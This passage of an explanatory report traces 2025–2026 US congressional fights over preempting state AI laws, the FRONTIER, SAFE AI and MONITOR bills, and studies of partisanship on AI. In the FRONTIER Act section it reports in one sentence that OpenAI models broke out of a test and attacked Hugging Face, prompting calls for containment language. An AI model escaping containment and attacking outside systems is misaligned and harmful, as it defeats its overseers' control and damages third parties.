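- **AI safety and privacy advocates** thought the ban would free the industry from accountability. EPIC, the privacy group, called it misguided "especially with no federal rules in place".

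Sanders supported Trump's budget bill and celebrated the vote as a win for it, while Cantwell opposed the bill. Many safety advocates want strong federal regulation, which a governor who cares about states' rights may well resist. Cruz blamed the defeat on China, a teachers' union leader, California Governor Gavin Newsom, and left-wing groups that wanted states to impose "woke AI". Brown and O'Brien pointed out that he did not mention the Republican officials.

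Supporters of the ban argued that a patchwork of state laws slowed the industry down and helped China. Altman had told Cruz in May that it was very difficult to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

### The defense bill and the executive order

Cruz tried again in September 2025 with a "light-touch" framework of five pillars, one of which was to prevent burdensome state AI regulations, Roll Call (2025) reported. The bill he released with it dealt with a different pillar and would have let companies ask for waivers from federal rules for two years at a time.

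In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the NDAA. Trump publicly told Congress to put it in the NDAA "or pass a separate Bill". Unlike the budget bill, the NDAA needed some Democratic votes in the Senate. Republican leaders gave up in early December, this time without a floor vote. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes opposition from other Republicans. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety laws, credited the defeat to a coalition that included parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers.

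Republicans in Congress had persuaded Trump to hold back a draft executive order while they looked for a bill. He signed the order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and agencies to look for ways to withhold funds. Trump made the civil rights dispute an argument for preemption as well, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that he said might force AI models to produce false results.

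An executive order cannot cancel a state law. A court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but Congress had passed no statute that conflicted with most state AI laws. Trump therefore also ordered his staff to draft a federal law for Congress. He said it should leave alone state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI, which meant accepting some of the opponents' exceptions after the failures of July and December.

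In March 2026, the White House published recommendations asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update. A Senate Republican proposal released at the same time would have paired preemption with an Energy Department study of loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon, similar to the one Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed in S. 2938.

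### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte wanted a bill that overrode state AI laws, and he needed a Democratic partner. He tried for months before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that she was moved by the announcement of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with Republicans Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam.

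For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left laws on the use of AI in place. It would also have preserved general laws and ordinary lawsuits, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. So a state could still have banned companion chatbots for children, but could not have required a developer to publish a summary of its training data, as California does.

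In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had federal duties for the first time:

- They would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.
- They would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in danger.
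- They would have to hire an outside auditor with a license from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center.
- They could be fined up to $1 million a day.

The remaining pages included something for each party. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs, and the Commerce Department would study whether the government had pressured AI companies into censorship.

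Most of the duties for developers came from state laws. California already required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, New York had passed a similar law, and Illinois was adding independent audits. Trahan's office said these laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The bill would have let a state attorney general sue under the federal standard but barred the state's legislature from tightening it for three years.

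Safety groups attacked the draft at once. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic member of Congress, called preemption a "generational mistake" that turned the floor set by states into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for taking loss of control seriously, but thought it offered too little to justify restricting the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from industry and labor as well. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

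The sponsors also could not schedule a markup of their own bill. Both sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, but neither held a leadership role there, IAPP noted. Comer and Raskin, who led House Oversight, had taken their bill from introduction to a committee vote in two days.

### How the frontier bills lost their preemption and most of their Republicans

The six sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. They dropped most of the material on workers and research and narrowed the preemption. The bill kept a single national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Peters said the national standard would spare companies "a fifty-state patchwork". Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI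 auditing, had criticized the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, partly because of its narrower preemption (Capitol Releases).

The bill came out the same week as news that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Houchin said the incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In August, Subramanyam asked for a September markup and new language on containing AI models, according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

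Committees were agreeing on AI more often than before, but the Republican leaders who control the House floor were not bringing the resulting bills up for a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the floor by 17 September.

Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were working on their own Senate bill. On 10 September it looked as if senators might introduce it within a week, according to Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Six days later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Thune and Schumer to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative Institute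 for Family Studies.

By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. The talks were private, so it is uncertain what divided the senators, but state laws are a likely cause, since Cruz had spent more than a year trying to override them. Companies were also pressing for their own versions. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would have overridden some state laws, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

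The proposals changed direction after the election. Jacobs, Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three bills provide for a regulator in the Commerce Department, evaluations of advanced models, and government power to block dangerous ones. None would override a stronger state law, which they called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

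| Proposal in 2026 | Stronger state laws | Republican sponsors | Main requirement for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Overridden for three years if they regulate model development | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Published safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Overridden on catastrophic risk transparency, audits and reporting | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Similar, with duties that depend on the developer's size |
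| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Left in place | None | Independent evaluations, no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, November) | Left in place | Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Left in place | None | A license before release |

Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not signed on to the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties and, according to Hashim and colleagues, the strictest. Under the act, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development. Most of the rules would not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

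The bill that gave the safety groups the most won a Republican sponsor, while the more moderate FRONTIER Act had lost three Republicans. Maloy said she supported the bill partly because it leaves room "for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". A Republican who cares about states' rights can find a federal minimum, however strict, easier to accept than a federal limit on state rules. But one sponsor is weak evidence of a larger group, and the 17 or so Republican governors who opposed the ban in 2025 have no votes in Congress.

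### One national rule or many

The best case for a single national rule starts with the fact that a developer trains a model once and sells it in every state. If California requires a change to a model's training, Texans get the changed model too, although they had no vote in California. Conflicting requirements would be worse, because a company might be unable to satisfy two states with one model. The federal government also has resources no state has, such as classified intelligence on weapons and laboratories that can test for them. LawAI added that the government had been relying on powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give companies no due process; a federal law could fix that.

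This argument is strongest for rules on how companies build models and weakest for rules on how people use them, since hospitals and landlords already follow laws that vary by state on almost everything else. The argument also depends on the state laws conflicting. So far the frontier laws mostly require the same things on different schedules, and a company with $500 million in revenue can meet the shortest deadline.

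Supporters of state action can point out that Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, while many states have passed their own. States also acted first on frontier AI, and Obernolte and Trahan based their federal standard on rules written by California, New York and Illinois. If the 2025 ban had become law, those states could not have enforced these rules, and the sponsors would have had much less to copy. A federal ceiling is also hard to raise, because an amendment normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and AI models change faster than Congress can amend the law. Even a three-year limit on preemption covers several generations of models.

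A federal minimum standard answers most of the safety objections, but it gives up most of what industry wants from a federal law, because companies would have to follow both the national rule and any stricter state rules. States may see less need to pass their own laws once a decent national minimum exists, but companies cannot rely on that.

### Why 99 votes did not produce a federal law

The senators who removed the ban in July 2025 had to agree only that it should not become law in that form. A governor defending state power, a mother who wanted chatbots regulated and a musician could all support removing it. To write a federal law, the senators would have had to decide who regulates AI, how strictly, and what happens to the state laws they had just saved. The task force had avoided those choices in December 2024, which is one reason 24 members from both parties could sign its report.

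The defeat also reduced the pressure for a federal law, because senators who mainly wanted states to stay free to regulate AI had already achieved that. States kept passing laws, including California's frontier AI law that September, which gave industry more reason to want a federal standard. But industry wanted a standard that would replace the state laws, which the coalition had formed to prevent.

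Most Republicans who supported regulating developers did so in exchange for preemption of state laws. The 2022 privacy bill involved a similar trade, and the FRONTIER Act fits the pattern. The version with preemption had three Republican sponsors and angered safety groups. Those groups were happier with the new version, which dropped preemption, but it had no Republican sponsors. The original Republican sponsors may have had other reasons to stay off the new text, since it also lets the government block models.

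Procedure made the imbalance worse. Republicans lost the 2025 ban on state AI laws because a few of their own senators withheld support, and they lost the version in the defense bill because leaders could not find the votes. Passing a law takes the support of a committee chair, 60 senators and the president, plus floor time in both chambers. Obernolte and Trahan had none of these. In the Senate, Cruz was a committee chair and Thune controlled the floor, but they still could not agree with Klobuchar.

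All the frontier bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them, which is unlikely with a few weeks left. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has asked the Senate's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI in the next Congress (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Democrats will then control both chambers and can hold a vote on a bill that sets a federal floor. They will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate and the signature of a president who demanded the opposite in 2025.

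## What counts and text analyses show about partisanship on AI

A few dozen members wrote most of the bills described so far, and they may be more willing than their colleagues to work with the other party. Some researchers and journalists have studied hundreds of members or bills at once by counting AI bills, sorting members by their public statements, or running software over bill summaries and hearings. Most of those who compared the parties found a difference, but their work shows much less clearly when that difference began.

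### Counting bills and witnesses

The usual source for the number of AI bills in Congress is the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of statistics. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* counted 173 pieces of legislation in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) that focused on AI or contained language about it, about 87 a year. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, from the 2024 edition, gives 88 proposed bills for 2022 and 181 for 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* lowered the 2023 figure to 171 and added 221 for 2024.

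Members proposed about as many AI bills in 2022 as in an average year of the 116th Congress, and roughly twice as many in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The count for the 116th Congress used Bloomberg Government data and may have been broader, so it is uncertain whether the number stayed flat before 2022. Part of the increase in 2023 is probably due to the calendar, because members usually introduce more bills in the first year of a Congress, as 2023 was. But the number rose again in 2024, a second year, so the calendar cannot be the main explanation.

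Hearings grew faster than bills. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Companies supplied 13 percent of the witnesses in the 115th Congress and 37 percent in the 119th, while the share from government fell from 35 to 10 percent. From 2017 to 2025, the House heard 29 witnesses on modernizing government, the oversight committees' usual subject, and 60 on AI governance in general.

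Few of the bills pass. In 2024 only four got through both chambers, fewer than 2 percent of the number proposed that year. That count understates what Congress does, because the Stanford researchers count a large law such as the NDAA once, however many AI provisions it contains. Their totals also depend on their method. They counted 27 American AI laws from 2016 to 2024, but only 25 from 2016 to 2025 after they changed the method.

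In *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025) reached a very different number. Using a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies, they counted 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most were parts of NDAAs and concerned national security. This count is a better measure of how much Congress enacts, but like the others, it doesn't compare the parties, so it is a poor measure of how far they agree.

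### Sorting members by hand

In June 2026 NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, published a database of members' views on AI. Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor there, collected public statements and bills and found enough to classify 256 senators and representatives, a little under half of Congress. Mathur counted 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents (which adds up to 255, not 256). Mathur usually classified members as "critical" if they had sponsored safeguards or spoken skeptically about AI, and as "positive" if they had argued for deregulation to advance AI. Those in between were "mixed".

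Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15 percent critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and fewer than 15 percent positive.

The groups mostly reflect members' views on regulation, which are not quite the same as their views on AI. Mathur's example of a positive member is Mike Lee, the Utah Republican, who wrote an article in favor of easier permits for AI infrastructure. But Lee also sponsored the GUARD Act, which would keep minors away from companion chatbots, and under Mathur's rule, sponsoring that bill would count as critical. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsored a moratorium on data centers, has said that AI is not inherently bad.

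Mathur emailed every member to ask whether their category was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. About a dozen Democrats moved from critical to mixed after their press staff called and wrote to object that "critical" oversimplified a nuanced position. Dave Min of California, for example, had said at a roundtable that if Congress did not think properly about AI, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". His statement to Mathur praised AI's innovation and then mentioned safety and jobs. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to positive.

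If those Democrats had stayed where they were, about 68 percent of the party would have been critical, nearly the reverse of the Republican split. Neither figure is clearly right. An office's reply to a reporter shows how it wants voters and donors to see the member. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Mathur that the industry's election spending affects members of Congress. But one alarming remark at a roundtable is weak evidence of a settled view, and some Democrats do worry about falling behind China. Either way, Democrats in mid-2026 seemed less comfortable as critics of AI than Republicans were as its supporters.

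The database leaves out the half of Congress that had said little about AI, which may well be less divided. It also covers only one point in time, and nobody seems to have sorted members the same way in 2022, so the evidence that they have changed comes from people's memories. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who arrived in 2023, told Mathur that much of the bipartisan work had since "ground to a halt". He put much of the blame on the hands-off approach Trump took at the start of his term, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

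### Software that reads bills and hearings

"When AI Meets AI", by the political scientist Heonuk Ha, published in *AI & Society*, analyzes 204 AI bills from the 117th and 118th Congresses (2021 to 2024). Ha explained the method in a Niskanen Center podcast interview, *Making AI policy* (2025). Ha worked from a short summary of each bill, usually 50 to 100 words, and used topic modeling, in which software groups texts by the words they tend to share. Ha named the five resulting groups technology and innovation, government operations and content regulation, research and education, data governance, and health care. Ha also scored the tone of each summary by counting words from lists of positive and negative terms.

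Democrats sponsored roughly 70 percent of the bills. They leaned towards education and public welfare, while Republicans leaned towards national security and reducing risks. The Democrats' bills were also more positive about AI.

The two studies measured different things, which could explain why this finding looks like the opposite of Mathur's. The summary of a bill that makes companies test for bias may score as positive because it is full of words like "trustworthy" and "fair", although Mathur would probably have called its sponsor critical. A Republican bill about defending the country from AI weapons would contain "threat" and "attack". The presidency had also changed parties by the time Mathur sorted members.

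Ha acknowledged that the summaries may omit important details and that naming the groups was a subjective judgment. Ha chose bills mainly by criteria from the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute. Most of those criteria describe rules, such as limits on AI use, transparency and oversight, which may be one reason Democrats sponsored so much of the list. The Stanford researchers counted 392 bills for 2023 and 2024 alone, almost twice Ha's total for four years.

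Counting bills by the lead sponsor's party also reveals little about coalitions. Comer and Raskin's bill on AI charters would count as Republican, and Peters and Cornyn's bill on chief AI officers would count as Democratic, though each had sponsors from both parties.

Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group, used similar software on 28 AI hearings from 2023. According to Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023), Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, and Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labor. The group also reported that Congress had moved during the year from talk of a new federal agency towards separate rules for each sector. Many technology companies prefer that outcome, so this finding deserves more suspicion than the one about the parties, which roughly matches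 Ha's. (Leach's close reading of six Senate hearings offers no comparable counts.)

The party difference at hearings is not new. Hurd and Kelly stressed different problems in 2018 and still signed a joint white paper, so differences in vocabulary are weak evidence that the parties can't form a coalition.

### Which framings gained attention

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied how framings of AI spread before ChatGPT. Schiff compared 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019 with about 4.9 million from the public and 5,773 New York Times articles, using software to look for three framings: innovation (economic growth), ethics (including bias, transparency and human rights) and competition (mostly with China). A message could contain more than one framing, or none.

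| Framing | Share of Congress's AI tweets | Share of the public's AI tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 28% | 19% |
| Ethics | 28% | 5% |
| Competition | 13% | 4% |

Schiff then used statistical models to test whether a rise in one group's attention tended to come before a rise in another's. When the public tweeted more about AI, members of Congress tended to do so afterwards. This held for public discussion of AI in general or its economic side, but not for discussion of its ethics. Members still used the ethics framing as often as the innovation one, so they probably picked it up elsewhere, such as from researchers or advocacy groups.

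Members used the competition framing least, although Schiff described a "remarkable bipartisan consensus" on it. How often members mention an argument is therefore a poor guide to how many of them agree with it.

Schiff warned that the models can show which group moved first but give only limited evidence of cause. Twitter's users were not typical voters. The main comparison treated Congress as a single group, so it does not show whether a framing worked better with one party. Catastrophic risk was not among the three framings, though Schiff noted that a safety framing had since grown.

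### When AI becomes a party matter in the states

State legislatures have passed far more AI laws than Congress, which gives researchers more votes to study. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also did four case studies of AI regulation passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022.

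Both sources of evidence indicated broad support from both parties, even for some regulation that might have been controversial. Jacobson and colleagues name four things that can end such agreement:

- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators can treat AI as something new, or as a new version of an old problem on which the parties already disagree.
- **The policy tool.** A task force is easier to accept than a binding rule.
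- **The people involved.** Academics can often speak to both parties, while civil rights groups or technology executives may signal a side.
- **The policy field.** A bill attached to policing, for example, can inherit all the arguments about policing.

Because AI touches many fields, sponsors can choose the one where a bill will meet the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". Portman and Peters arguably did this in Congress by putting AI under disaster preparedness, and Cruz did the reverse in 2024 by tying AI to the fight over diversity programs.

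The theory fits several of the congressional cases, but the evidence for it is limited. Fewer than 2 percent of the legislators answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they leave out any that failed because of partisan conflict. Both the survey and the cases end in 2022, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT made AI more partisan.

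In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether consumer protection divides the parties. They examined how each legislator voted on 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. Human readers classified a bill as consumer protection if it safeguarded the public or equal opportunity, Parinandi told the Niskanen Center. A ban on hiring software that rejects applicants because of their names would qualify, but a commission to attract data centers would not.

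Democrats and liberals were more likely to vote for the consumer protection bills. Parinandi said votes on the other bills followed no clear party pattern because both parties wanted to claim credit for economic development.

State legislators were already dividing along party lines over AI and consumer protection before ChatGPT. The House privacy bill of 2022 won Republican votes for a similar protection, but it also offered Republicans a single national standard, which no state legislature can provide. Parinandi called the state study dated because so much has happened since 2022. The study's two categories are also broad enough to hide differences between, for example, a privacy rule and a rule against bias.

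Later evidence from the states also suggests a partisan divide. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* draws on legislation from 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and describes Republicans as favoring minimal regulation and Democrats as favoring safeguards. Child protection seems to be an exception, as it is in Congress. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that state bills on nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material often had bipartisan support.

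### Measuring a change since ChatGPT

To show that ChatGPT changed how the parties work together, a study would have to compare the parties both before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Source | Years | Before or after the release | Compares the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's bill counts | 2019–2024 | Both | No |
| Schiff | 2017–2019 | Before | No |
| Parinandi and colleagues | 2018–2022 | Before | Yes, in the states |
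| Jacobson and colleagues | 2019–2022 | Before | Yes, in the states |
| Ha's bill summaries | 2021–2024 | Both | Yes, with all four years together |
| Chamber of Progress | 2023 | After | Yes |
| NOTUS | 2026 | After | Yes |

The counts are good evidence that ChatGPT increased Congress's attention to AI. House control changed in the same winter, but a new majority does not normally lead to a sevenfold increase in witnesses on one subject within a year. The counts cannot show whether the parties grew closer or further apart.

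Ha's data come closest to testing that. Ha connected the surge in bills with ChatGPT but described the party differences for the whole period. Comparing the 117th Congress with the 118th would show whether those differences grew, though not why. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) is better designed to measure change because it uses surveys from 2022 and 2023. But local officials do not vote on federal bills, and their views may differ from Congress members' views.

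No study seems to count cosponsors from each party and sort the bills by how they frame AI, though much of the material for one exists. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, lists the sponsor and cosponsors of federal AI bills and divides the bills into five categories by intent. Researchers can also trace where a bill's language came from. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) compared bills with model texts and found that the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 closely resembled a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

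Such a study would have to record whether each bill regulates companies or only agencies, because most efficiency bills don't regulate companies. It would have very little to compare on catastrophic risk, because the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 was one of the few bills to use that framing before ChatGPT.
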